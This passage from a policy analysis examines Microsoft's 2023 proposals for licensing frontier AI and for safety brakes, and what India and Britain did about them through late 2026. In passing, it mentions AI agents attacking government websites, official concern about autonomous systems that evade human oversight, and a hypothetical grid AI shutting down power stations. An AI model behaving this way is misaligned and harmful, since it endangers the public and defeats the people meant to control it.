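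Microsoft's proposals would require a licence for any of these datacentres that trained or ran highly capable models. The supercomputer on which OpenAI developed GPT-4 had more than 10,000 GPUs, so the British plan was big enough that it might have needed a licence, even with the chips spread over several sites. Microsoft does not address this in the pages on the investment. It promises "industry-leading responsible AI practices" and cooperation with the AI Safety Institute, neither of which would have required a licence.

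ITPro's article on the launch, *Microsoft believes the UK can become a "global leader in AI"*, described the investment in datacentres, chips and training before the policy proposals. It listed safety brakes and "a broader legal and regulatory framework" but did not mention licences, which Microsoft had proposed under the framework heading. City AM had put licensing in its headline eight months earlier, after Smith called for it on stage.

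## Did India or the UK adopt licensing or safety brakes?

As far as public documents show, by December 2026 neither country had adopted licensing for highly capable models or AI datacentres, or a requirement for safety brakes. India told platforms to get permission before releasing some AI systems, but dropped the rule after two weeks. The British government promised a law on the most powerful models but has not introduced one. Its nearest measure is a cybersecurity bill that covers datacentres. Ministers have also considered using it against AI that escapes human control.

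### India's two-week permission rule

In an advisory on 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI models to users in India. It also told them to make sure that their AI did not discriminate or threaten the integrity of elections. A general election was weeks away, and a few days before the advisory, Google's Gemini chatbot had angered ministers with an answer about the prime minister, Narendra Modi.

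Microsoft had proposed licensing in its India edition six months before the advisory, but no document links the two, and their schemes had little in common.

| | March 2024 advisory | Microsoft's licence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Under-tested or unreliable AI of any size | The few models at or near the frontier |
| Trigger | Offering the system to users in India | Developing or deploying the model, with notice before a large training run |
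| Main conditions | Labels warning that the output may be wrong | Risk assessment, outside testing, monitoring and a licensed datacentre |
| Who decides | The government, by no stated procedure | A new specialist regulator |

Under the advisory, a small chatbot that often got its facts wrong would have needed permission, while a far more powerful model might not have if its developer had tested it well. Microsoft's proposed licence would have covered the powerful model but not the chatbot. The ministry did not define "unreliable", and because all language models make mistakes, officials could have applied the word to any of them.

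The advisory's legal force was doubtful. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for IT, said it was not binding but showed where regulation was heading. After start-up founders protested, he said the permission rule was meant for large platforms and would not apply to start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission rule but still required platforms to label under-tested models.

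### India's guidelines of November 2025

The government never published a bill for the Digital India Act, which Smith had presented in the India edition as a coming framework for AI. In November 2025 the ministry instead released the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, drafted by a committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras. The committee saw no need for a separate AI law at that stage. It preferred to apply existing laws, amend them where they left gaps, and encourage companies to adopt voluntary safeguards.

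The committee did address some of the dangers that had worried Microsoft, listing loss of control among the risks of AI and recommending human oversight. It also wanted a database of AI incidents, a governance group to coordinate ministries and regulators, and a role for India's new AI Safety Institute in testing and research. Neither body would issue licences, and the advice on oversight would not create a new rule for electricity companies to follow.

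India made one part of its AI policy compulsory in February 2026, when it amended its rules for online platforms to require labels on realistic AI-generated images, audio and video. This resembles the "know your content" part of KY3C, but many governments were working on such labels, and there is no evidence that India took the idea from Microsoft. The international AI summit that India hosted the same month produced voluntary commitments. India is not known to have required licences or safety brakes since then.

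### Britain's promised law

The British government came closer to legislating for frontier models. Before winning the July 2024 election, Labour pledged "binding regulation" of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, according to *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The King's Speech that month, which set out the new government's legislative programme, promised more vaguely to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", according to UKTN's *King's Speech UK AI legislation plans explained* (2024). Labour's pledge covered the same few developers as Microsoft's proposals, but neither the pledge nor the speech mentioned licences.

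No bill followed. In January 2025 the UK government broadly accepted an AI action plan by Matt Clifford, a technology investor, whose 50 recommendations were mostly about growth. One was to increase public computing capacity 20-fold by 2030. Clifford also suggested a new central body with statutory powers, but techUK's *The UK's AI moment* explains that its purpose would have been to drive innovation if existing regulators failed to do so. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill. *UK: The King's Speech 2026*, by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), notes that the speech instead offered "sandboxes", in which companies can test new products, including AI, in controlled conditions.

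Pressure for a law grew in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents from American laboratories attacked government websites in several countries. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, replied that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan's reason was that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that it lacked the energy and datacentres to build such a system, and that its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

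Breese also quoted John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, who told the website Tech Policy Press that the minister was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners but is not forbidden to train. Copyright law is also a poor substitute for a model licence. It protects the people who wrote the training data, and a developer who had paid them all could still build a dangerous model. Nor does it cover models that developers train abroad and offer to British users.

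Within days Narayan sounded more willing to act. In a speech on 12 October, published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." He compared the present to the early factory age, when laws to protect child workers achieved little until Parliament created inspectors in 1833. He presented the AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until the government renamed it in February 2025, as the modern equivalent of those inspectors.

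### Testing without a licence

The comparison overstates the institute's powers, because factory inspectors could enforce the law, while the institute has no law to enforce and depends on companies to give it access. It has more than a hundred technical experts and does some of the work that Microsoft wanted from a licensing regulator, above all testing frontier models before release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* that two OpenAI tools beat the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours.

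In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, a House of Commons committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, hear about incidents, or get a company to act when the two disagree about safety. The committee identified ten gaps in British policy. Several correspond to conditions of the licence Microsoft described in 2023: there is no statutory access to models, no independent check on safety claims, no compulsory reporting of incidents, and no power to restrict or halt deployment.

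The committee's remedies differ from Microsoft's. It proposed targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. Unlike a licence, a duty to prevent harm lets a developer release a model without prior permission but holds the developer responsible for the consequences. The committee did want stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights.

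Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a frontier AI law on 6 December. He also opposed legally requiring independent testing before release. He worried that companies might respond by withholding their best models from Britain, and said that no country could pass such a law alone. In Corbett's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (2026), the Press Association quoted him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away. Constantin reported that officials also worried that a new regulator could cause the institute to lose its early access to American models.

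Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The EU has a general AI law and Britain has none, so the small gap suggests that most developers will accept considerable regulation to reach a large market. The comparison is not conclusive, because Britain is a smaller market than the EU, the AI Act does not require developers of general models to seek permission before release, and a single withheld model could matter a lot if it were the best one for finding security flaws. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, disagreed with Reynolds and said that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

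Smith had partly anticipated Reynolds's difficulty, since he wanted licensing to be part of an international code. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and its government plans to use it to develop a global code on AI. Nothing published so far shows that the code would include licences.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government introduced this bill in November 2025 to update Britain's network security rules, which already covered essential services such as energy, water and health. The bill's original text (2025) extends those rules to datacentres, to companies that manage other organisations' IT, and to services that control when electrical equipment draws power from the grid. Regulators could also designate "critical suppliers" to any of these.

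The bill overlaps with part of Microsoft's proposal for datacentres but falls well short of licensing AI datacentres. Operators would have to manage security risks and report serious incidents, as licensed operators would under Microsoft's proposal. But the bill covers datacentres based on their size, generally those of one megawatt or more, whether or not they run frontier models. Operators wouldn't need approval before hosting a highly capable model, and they wouldn't have to check whether a customer held a licence or report a suspiciously large training run.

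In August 2026 ministers added a power that looks more like a brake. They could order companies in critical sectors to stop using a supplier on national security grounds, and to modify, disable or remove its equipment, sometimes without naming the supplier in public. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) traced the idea to the restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei in Britain's 5G networks. A minister could perhaps use such an order against a distrusted AI supplier, but it would do little for a grid whose AI had started to shut down power stations, because the damage would be done long before anyone had drafted the order.

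In September, members of the House of Lords asked for something broader: emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, which Kelly (2026) described in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. This would also give the government control of the switch, whereas Microsoft wanted it built into the system.

The clearest sign of official interest in the problem came on 12 October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government said it would explore strengthening the bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from "AI loss of control risk", meaning autonomous systems that evade human oversight. It also wanted ways to identify and report near misses. Safety brakes are meant to address this danger, and the announcement covered many of the same services, but it did not require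 anyone to install a way to disengage the AI.

Later that month the government tabled a new clause that could go further. Elle Smith (2026) argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical commentary for the website UnHerd, that the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and penalise those that refused. On her reading, if an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier.

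Even so, the power would depend on who was using the model. A developer could train and release a highly capable model without permission, and the government could step in once an essential service relied on it. Microsoft also wanted to single out critical infrastructure, but its proposal included a compulsory brake, which this power lacks. Ministers might be able to add one by regulation if the clause is as broad as Elle Smith thinks, but Reynolds's remarks in December suggest that they do not want to turn the power into a general approval system.

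### Does licensing protect large firms?

Reynolds feared that large developers would leave, but opponents of licensing more often fear that it would entrench them. Meeting the conditions of a licence costs about the same however many customers a developer has, so the burden is heaviest for the smallest developers. Established companies are also likely to advise on the rules, as Microsoft had offered to do. In its February 2024 report on large language models, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned ministers about this kind of regulatory capture and urged them to make competition an explicit aim of AI policy. The committee had heard both Microsoft's request for licences and the objection from Rob Sherman of Meta that only large companies could manage them.

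Pratik Desai, whose start-up Kisan AI was training a low-cost model to recognise crop pests and diseases, called the permission rule in India's advisory terrible and demotivating. His model was nowhere near the frontier, so Microsoft's licence would not have applied to it. His reaction is therefore better evidence against a vague permission rule than against licensing as Microsoft designed it. Chandrasekhar's answer was to exempt start-ups, which would have been a poor approach for frontier models because a small company can also build something dangerous.

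Open models face a different problem that a cheaper or simpler licence would not solve. Microsoft wanted developers to protect a model from theft, know who was using it for sensitive purposes, and monitor it after release. A developer that publishes a model's weights can do none of these things for copies on other people's computers. The regulator would have to either relax the conditions or refuse a licence to any open model above the threshold. If it refused, users could not run such a model privately or adapt it to an Indian language without depending on an American company.

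The case for accepting that loss is that publication cannot be undone. The Commons committee noted that Chinese developers in particular are releasing capable open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and hard to control. But as Smith had recognised, a national licence does little about copies from abroad, so it would mainly restrict those who complied with it.

Microsoft replied that only a few models would need licences, and that infrastructure operators could build and license their own facilities instead of renting a large company's cloud. The first point is a good answer for most start-ups, which build applications on other companies' models. It is a weaker answer for a company trying to develop a model that would need a licence, and it holds only while the regulator keeps the licensing threshold up to date.

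It also does not apply to safety brakes. Microsoft wanted AI that controls critical infrastructure to run in licensed datacentres because of what the system does, even if the model is modest. A program that balances a local grid might run on an ordinary server, but its owner would still have to move it to a licensed facility or get a licence for their own facility. There could be many more such systems than frontier models.

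The second half of Microsoft's reply is true only in theory for many operators. A national grid company could probably afford a licensed facility, but a small water company would find it much easier to rent from a cloud provider that already had the licence. The Competition and Markets Authority found in July 2025 that Microsoft and Amazon, the two biggest providers in Britain, each had 30 to 40% of the British market for basic cloud infrastructure, and that Microsoft's terms for running its software on rival clouds were harming competition. Requiring datacentre licences could bring both companies more customers.

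The proposal could still be sincere and right, since a facility that controls a power grid ought to be secure, and large cloud companies are often better at security than a small utility. A government could reduce these companies' advantage by setting lighter conditions for small facilities that run only weak models, paying for shared public facilities, or making it easy to move between providers. Microsoft's offer of self-licensing included none of these measures.

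### Does Microsoft still ask for licences?

Microsoft does not appear to have asked openly for licences since the UK edition, though it was still doing so in the months after the India edition. On 12 September 2023, Smith testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, whose leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, had just proposed an independent body to license advanced AI. He welcomed their plan and also argued for safety brakes.

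Microsoft's next major paper for British politicians, *Harnessing the Power of AI for the Public Sector*, recommended neither licensing nor safety brakes. Microsoft wrote it for whoever won the 2024 election, and its seven recommendations included a centre for AI delivery, more training for public servants and an "AI-First" approach to government purchasing. It also reused the "technology stack", Smith's framework for assigning legal duties, to advise the Treasury on where to invest. The paper was about public services, so the omission does not prove that Microsoft had changed its mind, but Microsoft had chosen what to present to an incoming government that was promising to regulate frontier models.

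Owen Larter, who had recommended licences to the House of Lords in November 2023, contributed to a report on the promised bill in September 2024. The Tony Blair Institute's *Leading AI figures share recommendations ahead of 'AI Bill'* (2024) summarises the report's advice, which was to strengthen existing regulators, create no new regulator for AI as a whole, and keep the AI Safety Institute out of regulation. A new body that licensed only frontier models could have fitted this advice. The institute added that even the co-authors did not necessarily agree with every point, so the report is weak evidence of Microsoft's own view.

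By 2025 Microsoft's emphasis had clearly changed. Smith's January essay, *The Golden Opportunity for American AI*, warned the United States against slowing its companies with heavy-handed regulation. When he returned to the Senate in May, he talked mainly about infrastructure, skills and exports. Sam Altman, whose call for licensing Smith had endorsed two years before, told the same hearing that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. Microsoft's big announcements for the two countries that year were investments of $30 billion in Britain and $17.5 billion in India. In January 2026 Smith published promises about datacentres, but they concerned electricity bills, water, jobs and local taxes.

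Microsoft has not publicly withdrawn the 2023 proposals or explained why it stopped pushing for them. American politics is a likely reason it stopped. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and his administration treated regulation mainly as an obstacle in the race with China. Microsoft needed Washington's support for its datacentres and exports, so it had little to gain from asking for a licensing agency.
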